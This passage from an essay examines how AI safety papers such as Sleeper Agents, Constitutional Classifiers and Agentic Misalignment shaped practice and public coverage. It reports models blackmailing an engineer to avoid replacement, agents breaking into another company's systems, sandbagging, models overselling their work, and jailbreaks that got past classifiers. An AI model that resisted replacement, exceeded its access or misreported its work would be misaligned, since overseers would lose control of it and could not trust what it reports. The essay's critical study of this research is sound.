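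A primer for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests a more limited influence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* presents four cases of models misbehaving in experiments and recommends, among other things, testing for misalignment before and after release. Three of the four cases come from Anthropic's research, so demonstrations of this kind do reach people who write for policymakers. However, the primer doesn't include *Sleeper Agents* among its cases. It relies on later studies, in which researchers had not so directly trained the misbehaviour into the models, including *Agentic Misalignment*, the blackmail study. It also describes policymakers as less aware of misalignment than of misuse, which suggests that any effect of *Sleeper Agents* and its successors on opinion in government is still limited.

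Anthropic has changed its own practice, but it is unclear whether *Sleeper Agents* was a cause. In January 2024, the month the paper came out, Hubinger announced a new team to look for weaknesses in the company's own safety work. In a talk that October, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) introduced the team through the company's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks. The update requires an internal review of each report on a model's capabilities and safeguards. A company already worried about deceptive models would have had reason to fund the experiment, set up the team and add the review to its policy even if nobody outside had read the paper, so the order of events doesn't show that the paper led to the team or the team to the requirement. No company or government is known to have said that *Sleeper Agents* changed one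 of its decisions.

### How much the writing contributed

Part of the attention surely came from the title. Both the newsletter post and the explainer reuse the phrase "AI sleeper agents", and the explainer opens with a story about nuclear power plants before explaining what a sleeper agent is in espionage. A journalist can use that image to retell the result without technical vocabulary. This counts in favour of the claim because a title is part of the writing, but those few words of framing have little to do with whether the rest of the paper is clear.

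The result and the timing probably mattered more. Experiments on deceptive AI were still rare in early 2024, so this one was bound to attract attention, even if badly written up. Anthropic's name also helped, because a finding that standard safety training can fail is bigger news from the developer of a leading model than from two graduate students. Weissburg and colleagues had to match papers on author prominence for much the same reason.

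Any division of credit for the paper's fame is a guess, because no one can repeat its January 2024 release with a duller title or a less famous laboratory. The economics experiment gives some idea of how much the writing could have contributed. If six hours of professional editing improves a student's paper by a fifth of a standard deviation, better sentences are unlikely to explain why one safety paper became famous and hundreds of others did not. The week Hubinger spent choosing what to demonstrate is a more likely explanation.

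### A defence that Anthropic put to use

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 Anthropic paper that Perez co-wrote, is a useful comparison because practice clearly changed. It describes filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with things like chemical and biological weapons. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computing power. Anthropic began using filters like these in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

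The people who made that decision didn't need a paper to persuade them. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards before releasing any model that might give substantial help to someone making such weapons, and by May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model. It needed a defence, its own researchers had one, and the test results and drawbacks were available inside the company. Anthropic would very likely have deployed the filters even if the team had written only an internal memo. The company changed its practice because the method worked well enough with drawbacks it would accept, and the paper mainly records those results.

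By going public, Anthropic learned of weaknesses that its earlier testers had missed, three months before it relied on the filters in a product. In February 2025, it invited anyone to attack a demonstration version, and within about a week four participants had got through all eight levels. Publication also lets other companies copy the method. If one did so after reading the paper, that would be a clearer case of a paper changing practice than anything that happened at Anthropic.

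The comparison is a little unfair to *Sleeper Agents*, because a demonstration of a problem can only work by persuading someone, whereas a company can install a filter without anyone changing their mind. *Constitutional Classifiers* was also picked with hindsight because it succeeded, and many proposed defences have never protected a product. Still, a researcher who wants to change what a laboratory does next year may do better to bring it a defence that works and is cheap to run, especially if the laboratory has already promised to find one.

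## Objections: attention, overstatement and the time papers take

### Choosing projects that people already talk about

A commenter under Perez's 2024 interview on choosing projects described his method as starting from what "seems quick and easy" and watching what other people discuss. The commenter expected this to reliably produce publications that people talk about, but to have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

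Parts of the interview support the commenter. Perez says he doesn't have especially strong intuitions about alignment and may pick up a subject because people seem to think it matters. He urges collaborators to play with each new model while the easy experiments are still undone, but other groups can usually do the same. His paper on using language models to attack other language models grew out of a colleague's suggestion that a model could write the test questions. Perez says the idea now sounds obvious, which suggests that someone else would have thought of it before long.

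Perez replied that some existing research agendas are promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast team might double the amount of good work on one. He said people who think those agendas are unpromising, or already get more work than they deserve, should not use his method. He added that he also works backwards from problems, and gave *Sleeper Agents* and model organisms as examples. *Sleeper Agents*, the paper people most often cite for his influence, therefore didn't come from the method the commenter criticized.

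Perez guessed that the two of them disagreed about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of execution. If it is short of ideas, another well-run experiment on a familiar question adds little. Perez says in the interview that many areas are short of execution, with good questions going unanswered for years because nobody turns them into experiments. People had a similar argument over the LessWrong essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. One reply accepted that most work on today's models is "basically streetlighting", meaning that researchers look where looking is easy. But it said that extending this complaint to the entire field was a nirvana fallacy, the mistake of rejecting something because it falls short of an ideal.

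The commenter's argument also gives no weight to getting a result sooner. If a second group would have run the same experiment a year later, the first paper gives everyone an extra year to respond. That matters a lot to someone who expects dangerous systems soon, though a lead of two months would matter much less. Perez also tries to avoid duplication. When another group is pursuing the same idea and the two can't collaborate, he thinks one group should take it, and he is often happy to move on himself.

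The commenter's argument is probably stronger now that AI agents do much of the coding, because a project chosen mainly for being quick is more likely to have competitors.

### Demonstrations that sound like predictions

Even a well-chosen project can mislead people if they mistake a staged demonstration for a forecast. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make this complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* about research on scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it.

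They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected moments like this as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. After Terrace published, funders withdrew from the whole field.

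Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. In a study of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, the researchers had trained or told the models to underperform, so an obedient model would have underperformed too.

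They also think that results can seem alarming partly because of the cover story. A model told to recommend dessert A may waver if it learns that dessert B is better, and nobody would call this a threat to humanity. When the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, people treat the same wavering as evidence that models resist human control.

Their paper also contains a slip. It describes experiments on whether models admit to using a hint, and Perez co-authored one of the papers it cites for them. It first reports that models mention the hint in only 20–30% of cases, but later that they *fail* to mention it in 20–30% of cases. Even people who are trying to be careful can change results when they retell them.

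Researchers who build these demonstrations have accepted much of the criticism, especially the need for controls when a paper makes claims about how likely a behaviour is. Their best reply is that some tests have a different purpose and need no control group. If a developer believes its model always follows its rules, one clear violation disproves this. That is a good defence of looking for failures in strange settings, but it doesn't justify using the failure rate there to estimate the rate elsewhere.

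They are less willing to give up words such as "deceive" and "want". They argue that avoiding these words would make papers much harder for lay readers to follow and no more scientific. Deception is also hard to define without referring to beliefs, since it means trying to make someone believe what you think is false. Summerfield and colleagues use much the same definition, but want experimenters to establish that a model has the accurate belief before using the word. Authors can often avoid the problem by reporting what the model did. "The model sent an email threatening to reveal the affair" is easier to understand than "the model schemed", and commits the author to less.

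The dispute has continued over behaviour that no researcher scripted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI released some of the agents' written reasoning. In one passage, an agent called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and wrote "We should not." Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, cautions against picturing a humanlike being that reflects and plots, because a language model produced these passages in response to prompts. That is a fair warning about motives, but it does not cast doubt on the break-in itself.

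### How the blackmail result spread

The coverage of *Agentic Misalignment*, which Perez co-wrote, shows how much of a paper's meaning survives when others report it. The story began in May 2025 with a short passage in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's document on the new model's safety. Anthropic had placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. In a blog entry named after the later study, Willison called this one of the card's most entertaining details and said he was not surprised that it attracted a lot of media attention.

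Anthropic's fuller account came about four weeks later, so the first readers got the story without most of the details of the method. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, explained in the summary that the threat was part of a fictional test, but someone who saw only the headline could easily have thought the model had threatened a real engineer.

The full study covered 16 models from several companies. The researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called another scenario, in which models could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". But they also described the results as "a sign of a more fundamental risk" and wrote that the models had "calculated" harmful behaviour as the best path. A journalist could quote either set of statements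 accurately and give readers very different impressions.

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quoted the caveats at length. The number in the headline was the rate for two models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in one blackmail test. Two other reports changed what it measured:

- Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, reported that 96% of top AI models chose blackmail. With 16 models that is impossible, since 15 of them would be 94%.
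- NDTV reported that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed developers in 96% of scenarios", which turns fictional characters into developers and one test into many.

A Bloomberg essay opened with the scenario about the executive instead. Obsolete's *What Happens When AI Schemes Against Us* reproduces the essay's first lines, a question about whether a chatbot would kill you if it got the chance and the answer that it probably would under the right circumstances.

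Accurate coverage could still be lively. The headline *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* includes the forced choice. The article reports that every model tested committed blackmail, and that the researchers had seen no evidence of such behaviour in the real world.

Summerfield and colleagues write that the authors "admit" in supplementary material that they had shaped the scenario to encourage blackmail. That word is unfair if it implies that the authors hid this, because Nolan easily found similar caveats. The trouble came from headlines and summaries, which gave the 96% figure but were too short to include the conditions behind it.

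Defenders of the study also argue that a strange scenario is still relevant. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that common prompting tricks, along with choices and bugs in the software around a model, lead to many bizarre set-ups in real deployments. Hubinger stresses that the model was trying to avoid being taken offline purely for self-preservation, and finds this very scary in an AI. These are both good reasons to run the test, but they don't make 96% an estimate of how often a deployed model will blackmail anyone.

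### Popular findings that fail to replicate

Evidence from other fields suggests that even hundreds of citations don't mean that any of the citing researchers checked a result. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) looked at papers in psychology, economics and general science whose findings other teams had tried to reproduce. The papers that failed had more citations than the ones that held up, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations to failed findings acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. Their data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

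Safety demonstrations tend to go wrong differently from psychology findings. A psychology finding may fail to replicate because the original difference was luck. A 96% blackmail rate is very unlikely to be luck, and rerunning the same scenario on the same model would probably give a similar figure. But the rate might change in a different scenario, and an exact replication can't test that.

Attention may help here, because a famous result is more likely than an obscure one to attract people willing to try less contrived versions. *Agentic Misalignment* released its code, so outsiders need only paid access to the models to do this. But the 12% figure is a reason to doubt that their corrections will reach everyone who remembers the original.

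### Whether there is time to write papers

Some safety researchers think even a good paper takes too much time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, on how someone expecting human-level AI within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

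Hobbhahn's complaint is about conference delays, most of which a preprint avoids, but writing the paper still takes time. Perez allows four weeks per paper, which is about 4% of a two-year period. A team that writes three papers a year at that rate spends almost a quarter of its time on them, although some of those weeks go into experiments it should have run anyway.

Urgency is only part of the reason for the reluctance. In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported why safety researchers outside universities avoided academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first would be a good reason if nobody else needed persuading.

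A blog post can appear within days, and according to Transformer, discussion on LessWrong is faster and more detailed than in traditional venues. But some established academics dismiss the forum and much of what appears on it. Summerfield and colleagues cite an Apollo Research post that opened with a warning that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper's, and they point out that such warnings don't stop people from citing work as stronger evidence than it is. They accept that running every possible control could delay a study until it matters less, but they think the field puts too much emphasis on speed.

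Direct contact is even faster when a particular laboratory can fix the problem. Researchers who find a way round a company's safeguards should tell the company before they start writing the paper. But outsiders can't check a private briefing, and it reaches only the people who are briefed. Researchers inside a company may have no option but to raise a problem privately. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely searched papers there for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

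For technical readers, it often makes sense to send a short note before writing the paper. The blackmail story is a reason to be more careful with results that will interest the public. Journalists had a month to settle on a version of the story, based on a few vivid lines in a system card, before the full account appeared.

### Whether clear writing still signals understanding

Readers used to have some reason to trust a well-written paper, because it is hard to explain an experiment clearly without understanding it. AI has weakened that reason. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* announced that arXiv would limit each person to two submissions a month from October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

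The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, addressed authors' understanding more directly. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, they say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They allow authors to use AI, but limit each author to five submissions, publish the submissions with the authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work.

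A video is better evidence of an author's understanding than an abstract, though the author can read a script that an AI wrote. Answers to unscripted questions are harder to fake. They matter even more for safety experiments than for theorems, because a computer can check a formal proof even if its author doesn't understand it, but no program can confirm that an experiment tested what the paper claims.

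AI drafts may also hide problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems, and make sloppy output look good, mostly on difficult tasks that are hard to check automatically. Writing up an experiment is that kind of task. An author who asks for a more polished draft may get one that treats a failed control as a minor detail.

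Smooth prose is therefore weak evidence that the authors understand their work. Specific details are better evidence, especially when readers can check them. A paper is harder to fake convincingly when it gives the exact prompt, the number of runs, the explanation each control ruled out and the result that went against the authors, particularly if the code and transcripts are public. Clear writing also makes mistakes easier to find, whoever wrote it.

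### Checks before and after release

A writer can guard against some of these problems by stating what the experiment did not show as plainly as the finding itself. For the blackmail result, a writer might say, "We do not know how often deployed models would do this, because our scenario left them no harmless way to succeed." Saying only that "more research is needed" would not have prevented any of the mistaken reports.

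The limit belongs in the abstract, next to the number it qualifies, even if, as Nanda accepts, candour loses the paper some attention. Percentages need particular care, because readers will guess what they refer to if the abstract doesn't say. An abstract could say, "In one fictional scenario, two of the 16 models attempted blackmail in 96% of runs." A writer can also ask a colleague for the most alarming headline that the abstract seems to support, and add a sentence to the abstract if that headline is false.

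After release, the authors should read the coverage and ask for corrections to factual errors, such as a rate for two models reported as a share of all models. Some outlets may not respond, but the authors can put a short list of common misreadings beside the paper and link to it when those mistakes appear. They should also be available when the story breaks. Nolan's June article appeared before 8 a.m. New York time on a Monday and ended with a note that Anthropic had not immediately answered a request for comment sent outside normal working hours.
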